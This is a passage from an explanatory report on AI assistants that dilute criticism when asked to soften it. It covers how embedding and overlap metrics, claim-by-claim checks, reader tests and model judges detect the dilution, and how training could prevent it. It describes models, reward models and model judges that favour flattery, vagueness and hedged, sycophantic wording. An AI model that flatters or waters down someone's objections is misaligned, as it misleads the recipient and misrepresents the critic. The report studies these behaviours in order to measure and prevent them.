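The assistant should be much more conservative here. It can delete insults, but it shouldn't write new sentences in the reviewer's voice, not even "I know this leaves you little time." If deletion isn't enough, the editor can paraphrase openly ("The reviewer considers the main result invalid because...") or send the new version to the reviewer for approval. The recipient should also know that somebody edited the text. The same applies when a manager forwards an employee's complaint, but there softening also risks protecting the manager.

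#### The criticized party asks for the rewrite

The report's author might paste in the manager's note and write, "I can't face this. Can you make it nicer?" Some people can't use criticism that makes them feel stupid, as Nancy told Treglia, so a gentler version could help the author fix the report. But the author also has the most to lose from a diluted version, and may welcome being given one.

Here the assistant is telling the author what someone else thinks, so its account of the note is the assistant's own claim and must be accurate. However warm it is about the author's feelings, it should put the serious part where the author can't miss it: "The main thing is the 94% figure. Your manager won't let the report go to the board on Friday until you redo it."

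If the author wants a nicer version to show to a director, the assistant can help the author summarize the note fairly or argue against it, but it shouldn't write a milder text that the author could pass off as the manager's words.

#### The message is a safety warning

A supervisor writes, "Which idiot took the guard off the press again? Nobody runs it until it's back on. Sam nearly lost a hand." There is a case for softening even this message, because workers who feel insulted may argue about the insult or stop reporting near misses. But a worker who misreads a polite hint could be injured.

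The assistant can cut "Which idiot" and put the instruction first: "Do not run the press until the guard is back on. It is off again, and Sam nearly lost a hand." The pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's study preferred "we need to" over a bare command, but their ratings partly reflected how pleasant the wording was. A command is safer for workers who may glance at a notice for two seconds.

If the supervisor wants to leave Sam out for privacy, the assistant can write "someone nearly lost a hand," which still conveys the danger. The assistant should object if the supervisor wants to omit the danger itself, and should refuse to write a notice that makes the press sound safe.

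#### The assistant thinks an objection is wrong

Suppose the manager objects that the report has no cost estimate, but the attached copy has one on page 14. The assistant should keep the objection and say, "Page 14 seems to have a cost estimate. Do you still want to say there isn't one?" Silently deleting the objection would override the manager's judgment, and might be wrong, because the manager may have meant a different cost. But if the assistant kept it and said nothing, it would let the manager make an unfair and embarrassing complaint. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision.

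The assistant should leave matters of judgment to the manager unless the manager asks for an opinion. For example, the assistant might think that "meaningless" is too strong, since the figure still shows that satisfaction among all customers is at least 75%, but the manager has decided that such a wide range is useless to the board.

#### Readers have different norms of directness

The same wording may sound routine in one office and furious in another. If the author comes from a place where people criticize more indirectly, "meaningless" could sound harsher than the manager intends, and a faithful rewrite might need milder words to convey the intended severity. But a hint works only if both people know the convention behind it. An assistant that guesses someone's norms from a name or nationality will often be wrong.

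The assistant can safely adapt the greeting, the forms of address and how soon the note raises the problem. It should still include one sentence that states the demand outright. The user's account of how the recipient usually takes criticism is much better evidence than the recipient's nationality.

### When the assistant should say nothing

A manager who wants a kinder 50-word note in ten seconds doesn't want to answer a series of questions first and read a report on the changes afterward. Needless questions can also defeat their purpose. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit. Similarly, a manager who sees "I preserved all your objections" under every draft will soon stop reading it.

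The assistant can make the list, remove the insults and compare the versions without showing the manager any of this work. The manager sees only the draft and, at most, one or two sentences below it. A ten-word remark takes about three seconds to read, far less time than explaining to the board why the chart was wrong.

The assistant should return the draft without comment in these situations:

- Every objection and demand is still there, as serious and as certain as before, and the rewrite adds no fact, promise, admission or praise.
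- The only other changes are ones the user explicitly asked for, such as cutting the chart.
- The user wanted only spelling or grammar corrected, and the assistant changed nothing else.

Some users will say, "Just give me the text, no comments." The assistant should respect that, and it can do so honestly by making only changes that need no explanation, so it would leave out even the remark about the short deadline. The exception is a factual mistake that could seriously hurt the user or somebody else, which the assistant should point out in one sentence even if the user doesn't want it.

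## How to measure whether the criticism survived

An assistant can check one rewrite against its own list of objections. A developer who wants to know how often an assistant dilutes criticism has to score thousands of rewrites. The score should fall whenever an objection disappears or weakens, but scores from the most common similarity measures often don't.

| Measure | What goes in | What it computes | Dilution it can miss |
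|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Both texts | The share of words they have in common | A single changed word that lowers severity |
| Embedding similarity | Both texts | How close their numerical representations are | An added hedge, or one missing objection among several |
| Claim-by-claim check | The original's objections and demands, and the rewrite | Which of them survive, and how serious and certain they still are | A main point that is present but easy to overlook |
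| Reader test | The rewrite alone | What a reader thinks the critic believes | A lost point that no question covers |

### Word overlap

Troiano and colleagues report that researchers usually measure content preservation with tools from machine translation. One of these is BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases two texts share.

Simply counting shared words is enough to show the problem. The manager's verdict was "The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless". The sentence "The 94% satisfaction figure is accurate" reverses that verdict but shares five of its six words, an overlap of 0.83. "That 94% tells the board nothing" keeps the verdict but shares only "94%" and "the", an overlap of 0.33.

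Some researchers remove or mask the words that carry style and compare only what is left. This could work for words like "please", but they developed the method for sentiment, where the style words are the positive and negative ones. In the board note, it might remove "meaningless", the word that conveys most of the severity.

### Sentence embeddings

Embeddings avoid the problem with paraphrases, because the program that makes them, called an encoder, gives similar lists of numbers, or vectors, to similar content in different words. Researchers then compare two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

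cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Encoders crowd texts into a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains, so even unrelated texts get a large positive score. The size of that score depends on the encoder, so 0.9 from one encoder may indicate less similarity than 0.7 from another.

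Rescaling the scores can make them easier to interpret, but no rescaling that preserves their order can change which of two rewrites scores higher. That matters because encoders sometimes get the order wrong. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared three sentences with "Global warming is real":

| Sentence | Standard encoder | After extra training |
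|---|---|---|
| Flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt, saying the evidence is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The standard encoder put the flat denial closer to the original than the emphatic agreement was. Other researchers have found similar errors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation, and most of the encoders did not rate the paraphrase as much more similar than the negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about grants, identical except that funding "may" be available in one and "may very well" be available in the other. Negating one of the sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

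The extra training in the table used 31,000 sentences, each with four negated and two hedged versions. It raised the encoder's average score on four negation tests from 32 to 54 out of 100. Truong and colleagues also trained the encoder to place a hedged sentence near the original, so "I will probably go to school" counts as a match for "I will go to school". That is sensible for a search engine, but it could make the encoder worse at checking criticism, because it is trained to ignore the "probably" in "The figure is probably meaningless".

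In a recent experiment, adding hedges barely changed the usual similarity scores. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers to sound less confident while keeping their scientific content. Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words. The average embedding similarity to the originals was still 0.998, even though the researchers compared passages rather than whole papers to avoid inflated scores. A measure of word overlap gave 0.993.

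AlignScore, a program that estimates whether one text supports the statements in another, gave the hedged papers 0.895, the lowest score of any version in the study. Deleting the hedges and other markers of confidence before the comparison raised the score to 0.935, so those words accounted for part of the low score. The researchers wanted to change the tone without changing the science, and they reasonably took these scores as evidence that they had. But the manager's certainty about the 94% figure is part of the criticism, and a score of 0.998 would not show that it had been lost.

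### How a text can score 0.95 and still change its meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of students' essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Another study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, seems to suggest that rewriting is safe. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts, including stories, essays, news articles and political speeches. They found that 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the models "largely maintained the original meaning".

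Both findings can be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Sourati and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, to measure how close each rewrite was to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' changes with the students' own, which were smaller. A rewrite can be close to its original by the encoder's measure and still differ from it more than the writer's own revision would.

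A high score also leaves room for a missing objection. Suppose an encoder represents a text by the average of its sentences' vectors, each of length 1. Suppose also that any two sentences in the board note have a cosine of 0.5, because they are about the same report. Without the insult, the note has four sentences. If a rewrite drops the one about the chart and leaves the other three unchanged, the cosine between the two texts is

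7.5 / √(10 × 6) ≈ 0.97

Here 10 is the squared length of the sum of all four vectors, 6 is the squared length of the sum of the remaining three, and 7.5 is the dot product of the two sums. The rewrite omits an objection of severity 2 but still scores above 0.95. Dropping one sentence from a 20-sentence complaint would leave a score of 0.999. Real encoders don't just average sentences, but they also have to compress a whole text into one vector.

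Sourati and colleagues also checked a small sample by hand. Four members of the team rated 20 pairs of texts, all stories from Reddit, and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant that the information differed only in minor ways. But what counts as minor depends on the text. In one of their examples, a narrator tied to a chair can rotate their torso "back and forth", while in two of the rewrites they can only twist it "slightly". That hardly matters in a story, but a similar change to a criticism could make a serious fault sound like a small one.

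The prompts asked for ordinary improvements, such as better grammar, clarity or flow, and several told the model to keep the meaning. None asked for a kinder text, so although the 87% is good evidence that polished texts stay on topic, it is weak evidence about softened criticism.

### Politeness transfer

Even the standard example of successful politeness transfer loses some of the criticism's substance. Troiano and colleagues explain that politeness transfer would turn "You are wrong" into "I think you might be mistaken". The new sentence is politer, but "I think" and "might" also make the speaker sound less certain. A system that learned from many such examples would learn to dilute criticism.

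The problem is easy to overlook because the early research was about requests. In 2013, researchers released about 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, each rated for politeness. In *Politeness Transfer* (2020), Madaan, Setlur and colleagues introduced the task of making a sentence polite while preserving its meaning. They released 1.39 million sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron, each scored automatically for politeness, and tested their system on 800 requests.

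One model in the system marked the places in a sentence where polite phrases could go, and a second model filled them in. "Send me the data" might become "Could you please send me the data", and the recipient would still know exactly what to send. Requests can often be made polite this way without any loss. But "please" doesn't fit a verdict like "You are wrong", so the obvious substitute is a hedge.

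Madaan and colleagues also excluded openly insulting sentences, because a list of offensive words can typically neutralize them. The board note contains an insult with no offensive words, followed by three verdicts, so a system's success on their task is weak evidence that it would soften the note well.

Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing*, asked whether a message comes across as politely as its sender intended. Microsoft's translation service, for example, gave the same Chinese sentence for "Could you please proofread this article?" and "Can you proofread this article?" Their program chose from 18 politeness strategies, such as thanks, apologies and hedges, to make this gap as small as possible:

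| politeness the sender intends − politeness the receiver perceives |

The strategies are interchangeable if they add up to the same politeness, and the formula has no term for certainty. If "please" would get lost in translation, the program could replace "Please add a citation" with "Maybe some kind of citation is needed." The second sentence might be just as polite, but the receiver could think the citation is optional.

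Fu and colleagues were right, however, to compare what the sender means with what the receiver understands. Researchers could do the same for severity by asking the critic how serious a fault is, and asking the recipient how serious the critic thinks it is.

### Checking claim by claim

A claim-by-claim check has three steps. First, a person or a model lists the objections and demands in the original, with the severity and certainty of each. The second step is to test whether the rewrite *entails* each item, meaning that anyone who accepts the rewrite must also accept the item. The third is to rate the severity and certainty of the items that survive.

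The checker needs to test entailment in both directions. Asking whether the original supports the rewrite catches invented praise, but it lets every added hedge pass, because "The figure is meaningless" entails "The figure may be meaningless". Asking whether the rewrite supports the original catches the hedge, because the reverse entailment doesn't hold.

Counting hedges can't replace the rating of certainty. Truong and colleagues, citing earlier research, give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of doubt without a hedge. An assistant could write "It would be good to confirm whether the figure holds up", and a program that looked for words like "maybe" would find nothing.

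#### Scoring the diluted note

The diluted board note dropped the chart and turned the Friday condition into a suggestion. It shows how much the scoring rule matters. The two scores below are an illustration, not a published metric. For each item i, let b be its severity in the original and a its severity in the rewrite.

Coverage = items still mentioned / items in the original = 3 / 4 = 0.75

Severity kept = Σ min(a, b) / Σ b = (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 3) = 3 / 9 ≈ 0.33

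The rewrite keeps only a third of the severity, but a checker who looks only for topics will think it mostly faithful because it still mentions three of the four items. A strict entailment test gives an even lower score, 1 / 4 = 0.25, because only the sentence about the cost estimate still makes the manager's full claim.

Taking the smaller of a and b prevents an exaggeration from making up for a loss. If the rewrite had called the missing cost estimate a fatal flaw, which the manager never did, a simple sum of the new scores would rise from 3 to 5. A checker should count exaggerations separately.

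Adding up severities treats three small gaps as equal to one fault that stops the report, so it helps to state the largest single loss as well. In the diluted note, the largest loss is two levels, and the figure, the chart and the demand each lost that much.

#### Additions

Neither score measures what the rewrite adds. The version of the note that called the report "thoughtful" and blamed a lack of time would score a perfect 1.00 on both, because the objections and the demand all kept their severity.

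To catch additions, the checker lists the claims in the rewrite and looks for each one in the original. The diluted note makes five claims. Two of them, that the report reads well and that the board will find plenty to discuss, are not in the manager's note, so only 3 / 5 = 0.60 of the claims are the manager's. The checker also has to judge how much harm each addition does, because acknowledging a short deadline does less harm than implicitly promising that the report will go to the board.

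#### A published example

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to evaluate reviews of scientific papers. A model splits the reviews into separate flaws, checks each flaw against the paper and labels it critical or minor. A reviewer's score is the share of the known critical or minor flaws that the review mentions. Tone gets a separate rating, so a polite review can't earn credit for a flaw it leaves out.

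They chose this approach partly because overall similarity works poorly for reviews. They cite a test of BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings. A review's score fell by only 1.79 to 2.63 points when it was compared with reviews of the wrong paper.

PRISM also checks whether the critical flaws come first. The severity of each flaw is divided by log₂(p + 1), where p is its position in the review, so that later flaws count for less. The sum is then divided by the highest sum that any order could give. With the severities from the board note, a rewrite that mentions the cost estimate first, then the chart and then the figure scores

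(1/1 + 2/1.585 + 3/2) / (3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2) = 3.76 / 4.76 ≈ 0.79

Criticism that keeps the original order scores 1. This score can reveal a buried main point that a coverage measure would miss, but it would also penalize a critic who deliberately saved the worst fault for last.

PRISM compares reviews with a paper, not a softened review with the original review. A version adapted to softening would depend heavily on the first list. If the model that makes the list omits the chart, no later step can detect that the rewrite dropped it.

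### Asking a reader

In a reader test, someone who hasn't seen the original reads the rewrite and states what the writer thinks. The researchers then compare that answer with the writer's actual position, so they don't need to match sentences between the two versions.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind in which models did both the writing and the reading. The test used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". A model received one proposition and one of five stances (agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly) and wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each proposition and stance.

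The results for each proposition form a five-by-five *transition matrix*. Each cell is the probability that the reader chose the column's stance when the writer had received the row's stance. If the reader always recovered the original stance, the diagonal cells would all be 1 and the rest 0. The *stance preservation rate* is the average of the diagonal cells across all propositions. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.2.

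None of the nine models reached 0.7:

| Model | Preservation rate | "Agree" preserved | "Disagree" preserved | Shifted from moderate to strong | Shifted from strong to moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.599 | 0.168 | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.505 | 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.122 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.147 | 0.136 | 0.328 | 0.002 |
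| GPT-4o mini | 0.570 | 0.108 | 0.310 | 0.246 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 A3B | 0.545 | 0.268 | 0.441 | 0.216 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.519 | 0.348 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.768 | 0.104 | 0.174 | 0.085 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.438 | 0.484 | 0.244 | 0.158 | 0.087 |

The last two columns are shares of all trials. Moderate stances were preserved least often. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" at least 98% of the time, but "agree" and "disagree" only about 14% of the time. Most of its errors made a moderate stance stronger. Only two of the five stances can shift this way, so the highest possible share of trials with this error is 0.4, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.328.

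In all nine models, moderate stances became strong more often than strong ones became moderate, which is evidence against the idea that models always soften what people think. Shifts to neutral, the closest thing here to false balance, were also rare, at 8.2% of trials for Gemma 3n E4B and no more than 1.5% for any other model. Röttger and colleagues also found a drift toward stronger opinions when models rewrote people's political paragraphs.

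The experiment didn't test rewriting, however. The model received only a label like "disagree" and had to invent all the arguments itself. An assistant softening the board note starts with the manager's own words, and the request to be kind pushes it toward milder wording. Also, a reader choosing among five stances could still pick the right one after the rewrite had dropped two of the original's three objections.

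#### Attempts at repair

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to raise the preservation rate. Giving GPT-4o mini worked examples, shuffling its answer options or asking it to check its own work made almost no difference. The best result, 0.775, came from asking GPT-5.4 to compare the argument with the stance as an impartial third party would, and letting it reason for longer before answering. Without the longer reasoning, the third-party instruction reached only 0.637. With it, "agree" survived 72% of the time and "disagree" 67%, but "neutral" fell from 70% to 61%.

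The rate counts every error equally, so it treats a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly" the same as a complete reversal. When measuring criticism, researchers would do better to weight each error by its size. Liu and colleagues note that the same matrix allows this, although someone has to choose the weights.

#### Errors by the reader

A low score may come from an error in reading the argument rather than in writing it. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave nine people 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". A majority read each of the 20 arguments meant to agree with the proposition as disagreeing, so the model had made the error when writing them. GPT-5.4 consistently read the arguments meant to disagree moderately as disagreeing strongly, but no majority of the people read any of them that way, so there the error was in the model's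 reading.

Individual people agreed with the majority 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority. The study covered only one proposition, but it suggests that some of the apparent drift toward stronger stances happened because the model exaggerated what it read.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes misclassified a cautiously worded argument as one for the opposite side. A model reading a tactful board note could make the same mistake. If the note began with the concession that the figure is right for the customers who stayed, the model might classify the manager as approving of the figure, and a faithful rewrite would fail the test.

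### Biases of model judges

Models can judge thousands of rewrites cheaply, but their judgments depend on style as well as substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six models two versions of each of 504 papers, one worded confidently and one full of hedges, and asked for a review and a score. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

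A judge with this bias would penalize added hedges, but it could also reward an assistant for making an unsure critic sound certain. If the manager had written "I think the chart may be misleading", a faithful rewrite would have to keep the doubt, but the judge might rate a version without it higher.

Another bias may work in the opposite direction. In the workplace game by Nguyen and colleagues, stronger models tended to prefer subtler emails. It isn't clear which bias would be stronger if a model chose between two softened versions of a complaint.

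Phan and colleagues also point out that judges that give a text one overall score are biased toward answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing. Such judges are also poor at locating the weak passages in a review. In PRISM, the model therefore only extracts and labels individual statements, and a formula computes the scores. Twenty experienced researchers labeled some of the same statements so the team could check the model's labels.

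Scores also vary by chance. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper ten times, the scores typically varied by about half a point on a ten-point scale for four of the models, and by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single score can't reliably show that one rewrite is slightly more faithful than another.

For softened criticism, it is safer to ask a judge "Does this text say that the report must not go out on Friday?" than "Which version is better?" The judge should come from a different company than the model that did the rewrite, and shouldn't know which model did it.

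### A benchmark for softening

A benchmark that tested softening directly would start with real criticisms whose writers can answer questions. The writers would list their objections and demands and rate the severity and certainty of each, since only they know what they meant. Some criticisms should be tentative, to catch assistants that exaggerate, and some should contain at least ten objections, to catch assistants that merge them.

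Each assistant would revise every criticism in response to several separate requests, such as "make it kinder", "make it more professional" and "make it more balanced". It would also be asked to correct only the spelling, to show how much it changes the criticism when nobody has asked for a new tone.

People in the position of the recipient would then read one version each and answer the same questions. For the board note, the questions could be:

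| Question | Answer that matches the note |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with the report? | The figure leaves out customers who cancelled, the chart hides a fall, and there is no cost estimate |
| Which problem is the most serious? | The figure |
| How sure is the manager that the figure is meaningless? | Certain |
| Can the report go to the board on Friday as it is? | No |
| What has to happen first? | The author has to redo the figure |
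| What does the manager like about the report? | The note doesn't say |

The last question is there to catch invented praise.

Another group should answer the same questions about the original. Recipients misunderstand blunt messages too, and comparing the two groups shows how much confusion the rewrite added. The rewrite's readers might even do better, if people understand a calm note more easily than an angry one.

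This takes a fair number of readers. Suppose that 90% of people who read the originals understand the main demand, and that researchers want to detect a fall to 80% among those who read the rewrites. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), each group needs about

7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196 people

Comparing four assistants and the originals would take almost 1,000 people, and more if many of them read the same few criticisms. Researchers could have people judge a sample of the rewrites and use model judges for the rest, as long as the two agree on the sample.

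The benchmark also needs diluted rewrites to test the measures. Researchers could take a faithful version and make one known change, such as deleting the chart, adding "may be" before "meaningless" or turning the demand into a suggestion. If a judge passes these versions, its scores for real rewrites mean little. The benchmark should also include faithful versions with very different wording, because a judge that fails those is only measuring overlap in wording.

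Tone and substance should have separate scores. An average could give the same mediocre score to an assistant that returns the board note unchanged and one that replaces it with "Great work!", although the first softens nothing and the second keeps none of the substance. A useful comparison is the original with only the insult deleted. That version keeps every objection and takes a few seconds to make, so an assistant's rewrite is worth having only if recipients find it easier to accept and understand it just as well.

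## How to train a model to keep the criticism

Developers commonly teach a model what people like through preference training. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict their choices, then uses its scores to train the assistant. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

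P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In the formula used to train the reward model, an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. The formula doesn't account for why raters preferred an answer. If they choose a diluted board note over a frank one 73% of the time because it sounds nice, the reward model learns to score the diluted note one point higher, and the assistant learns to write more notes like it.

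### Why preference training may reward dilution

A rater comparing a warm version of the board note with a firm one may not go back to the original, and so may not notice that the warm version leaves out the chart. The rater also doesn't have to redo the figure, as the author does, or answer to the board, as the manager does, and never hears about it if the 94% figure goes out unchanged.

This explanation is an inference. Nobody seems to have trained a model on ordinary preferences and then measured whether it diluted criticism more than before. Related evidence includes Zhao and Hawkins's study, in which evaluators preferred the models' replies to people's, perhaps because the models' replies sounded nicer.

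The reward model can also add a bias that the raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, flattery or vagueness. When one answer was vaguer, making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, four reward models made a different choice from most human raters more than half the time, and they chose the vague answer far more often than people did. Across five features, the reward models' choices correlated positively with the feature (+0.36), while people's correlated slightly negatively (−0.12). Commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The study tested answers to questions, not rewrites, but its results suggest that careful raters alone wouldn't prevent dilution.

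Developers could also show raters the consequences of a model's feedback. In *RLHS* (2025), raters saw simulated outcomes of a model's advice before judging it. Training on their judgments produced more useful advice than training on immediate impressions, and users remained highly satisfied. To judge softened criticism, raters could see what the report's author did after reading each version.

### How training changes the balance between honesty and kindness

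Murthy and colleagues, who fitted the polite speech formula to models' choices of phrase, provide more direct evidence about training. They tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget and a medium one. In the formula, φ is the mix of motives the speaker wants to show, and a higher φ means that mix leans more toward being informative. When the prompt set no goal, φ was 0.23 higher with low reasoning than with none, and 0.21 higher with medium reasoning than with none. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the researchers compared different models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it.

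Prompts changed φ more in models than in people. People's φ was 0.49 when they wanted to inform, 0.37 when they wanted to be kind and 0.36 when they wanted both. The models' φ rose much higher when they were told to be informative and fell sharply when they were told to make someone feel good. Under the feel-good prompt, all three model families put little weight on information or actual kindness and a lot on self-presentation. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophantic speakers, who mainly want to appear kind, but didn't check the prediction against models known to be sycophantic.

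The models shifted most sharply toward this pattern between no reasoning and low reasoning, so letting a model reason may strengthen the effect of a request for kindness. When the prompt asked them to be both kind and informative, the models balanced the two goals more evenly. A developer could therefore expand "make it kinder" into an instruction to be kind and keep the message informative.

The researchers also followed two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, through preference training. They trained each model on two datasets with two methods, for eight combinations in all. The UltraFeedback dataset contains AI-generated judgments that emphasize following instructions, truthfulness and honesty, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the two methods, PPO trains on a reward model's scores, and DPO trains directly on the preference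 pairs.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on UltraFeedback ended with more weight on information, and those trained on HH-RLHF with more on kindness. But the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the preference data. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with every dataset and method, and the data only shifted each model from its own starting point. PPO and DPO mostly gave similar results, though φ settled near 0.7 for every model trained with PPO and rose almost to 1 for Qwen with DPO.

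The experiment may understate the effect of data and method. Each model went through the preference data only once, and the reward model used for PPO had learned from parts of both datasets. The models also chose from a list of options and never rewrote a criticism. Still, a developer would be wise to test several base models for dilution before collecting any preferences, and again early in training.

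### Examples that differ only in substance

To teach a model to keep criticism, a developer needs examples in which the model can't identify the right answer by its politeness. Each example can contain a harsh original, a faithful softened version and an equally polite version that dilutes the criticism.

| Original | Faithful version | Diluted version |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you even look at this data?" | "The report has three problems, and I'll start with the most serious." | "The report has three gaps, and I'll start with the biggest." |
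| The 94% figure is "meaningless" because "you left out every customer who cancelled" | "The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless at the moment because it leaves out every customer who cancelled." | "The 94% satisfaction figure is incomplete at the moment because it leaves out some customers who cancelled." |
| "The chart starts at 80, which hides the fall since March." | Unchanged | "The chart starts at 80, which makes the fall since March a little harder to see." |
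| "There is no cost estimate." | "The report also has no cost estimate." | "The report also has no cost estimate." |
| "This cannot go to the board on Friday until the figure is redone." | "I know this leaves you little time, but the report can't go to the board on Friday unless you redo the figure." | "I know this leaves you little time, but the report would be stronger on Friday if you redid the figure." |

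Both rewrites contain the same courtesies and are about the same length. If the diluted versions always had more compliments, the model might learn to avoid compliments but still write "incomplete".

The two versions are hard to make equally polite, because "incomplete" is gentler than "meaningless" even without added courtesy. The developer can ask people to rate the politeness of both versions, then remove courtesies from the diluted one until the ratings match. In some triples, the diluted version should even be less polite.

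Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, built similar pairs to train a model to write feedback on scientific papers. They took reviewers' comments that the papers' authors had accepted and promised to act on, and had GPT-5 mini rewrite them to be generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or unsupportive, one flaw at a time. They trained their model to prefer the original comments. They also trained it on pairs built from comments that authors had accepted or rejected.

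The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave better feedback than the original model. Thirteen researchers who received feedback on their own papers judged 58% of its comments valid, compared with 42% of the original's, and rated its comments more specific (3.5 against 2.9 on average). Gemini 3 Flash did better than both. The damaged comments were one part of the training, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

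An AI judge correctly identified the vague comments 94.5% of the time, but gave them only 1.86 out of 3 for how clearly they had become worse, compared with 2.98 for inaccurate comments. Subtle dilution may therefore be harder to produce and check than plain error. Also, the "unsupportive" versions replaced hedged wording with blunt wording. A model that learns to prefer the hedged comment learns the habit that dilutes criticism, so a developer should replace bluntness with respect or reasons rather than hedging.

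Authors' responses to feedback are an attractive training signal because authors have to act on it. But training on them could reward diluted criticism, since an author may accept "You might include cancelled customers" more readily than "The figure is meaningless". A developer would have to check what the author changed as well as whether the author agreed.

#### Examples without praise

In many triples, the critic should give no praise and the faithful version should add none. The rejected version could differ only by adding "You've put together a thoughtful report." Other originals should contain praise that the faithful version keeps, or the model may learn to delete all praise. Some originals should also contain tentative criticism, with a rejected version that makes the critic sound certain.

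Bharadwaj and colleagues' attempt to correct reward models shows why this variety matters. They added pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models to reject that answer. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But their disagreement with people about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they had already favored flattering answers less than people did and the training made them favor those answers even less.

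### Designing the reward

A developer can also train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of each criticism, a program scores them, and training makes versions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer has to decide how the score should combine tone with retention, the share of the original's severity that a rewrite keeps.

Suppose the diluted board note, with its cheerful opening and missing chart, scores 0.9 for tone and 0.33 for retention, and the faithful version scores 0.7 and 1.0. The tone scores and weights here are illustrative. If tone has a weight of 0.8 and retention 0.2, the diluted note wins:

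Diluted: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.79

Faithful: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.76

If a rewrite instead has to score at least 0.9 on retention to get any reward, the diluted note gets 0 and the faithful one still gets 0.76.

Lowering the weight on tone below about 0.77 would also make the faithful version win. But with any weighted sum, the model can make up for a dropped objection with a warmer tone. With equal weights, for example, the faithful version scores 0.85. A rewrite that drops only the cost estimate keeps 8/9 of the severity, and if this raises its tone score to 0.85, it wins with 0.87.

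For long complaints, the developer should limit the loss on any one objection as well as setting a minimum for the total severity retained. If the severities in a complaint add up to 30, a rewrite can drop an objection of severity 2 and still retain 93% of the total.

A strict minimum can slow learning at first. If every version the model writes falls below it, they all score 0, and training can't favor the better ones. The developer can first train the model on faithful examples, or reward only retention below the minimum and both retention and tone above it.

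Researchers have used similar rules for other kinds of rewriting. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) rewrites training data and counts its other rewards only if the rewrite passes a check that it still fits the task. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained an editing system to make texts more readable. It preserved 93% of the content with penalties for lost meaning and changed length, but only 62% without them. This is because deleting words is an easy way to make a text more readable, just as deleting objections is an easy way to make criticism kinder. The penalty for lost meaning relies on sentence embeddings, however, so a similar one could still miss the loss of "may be meaningless".

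#### Checklists as rewards

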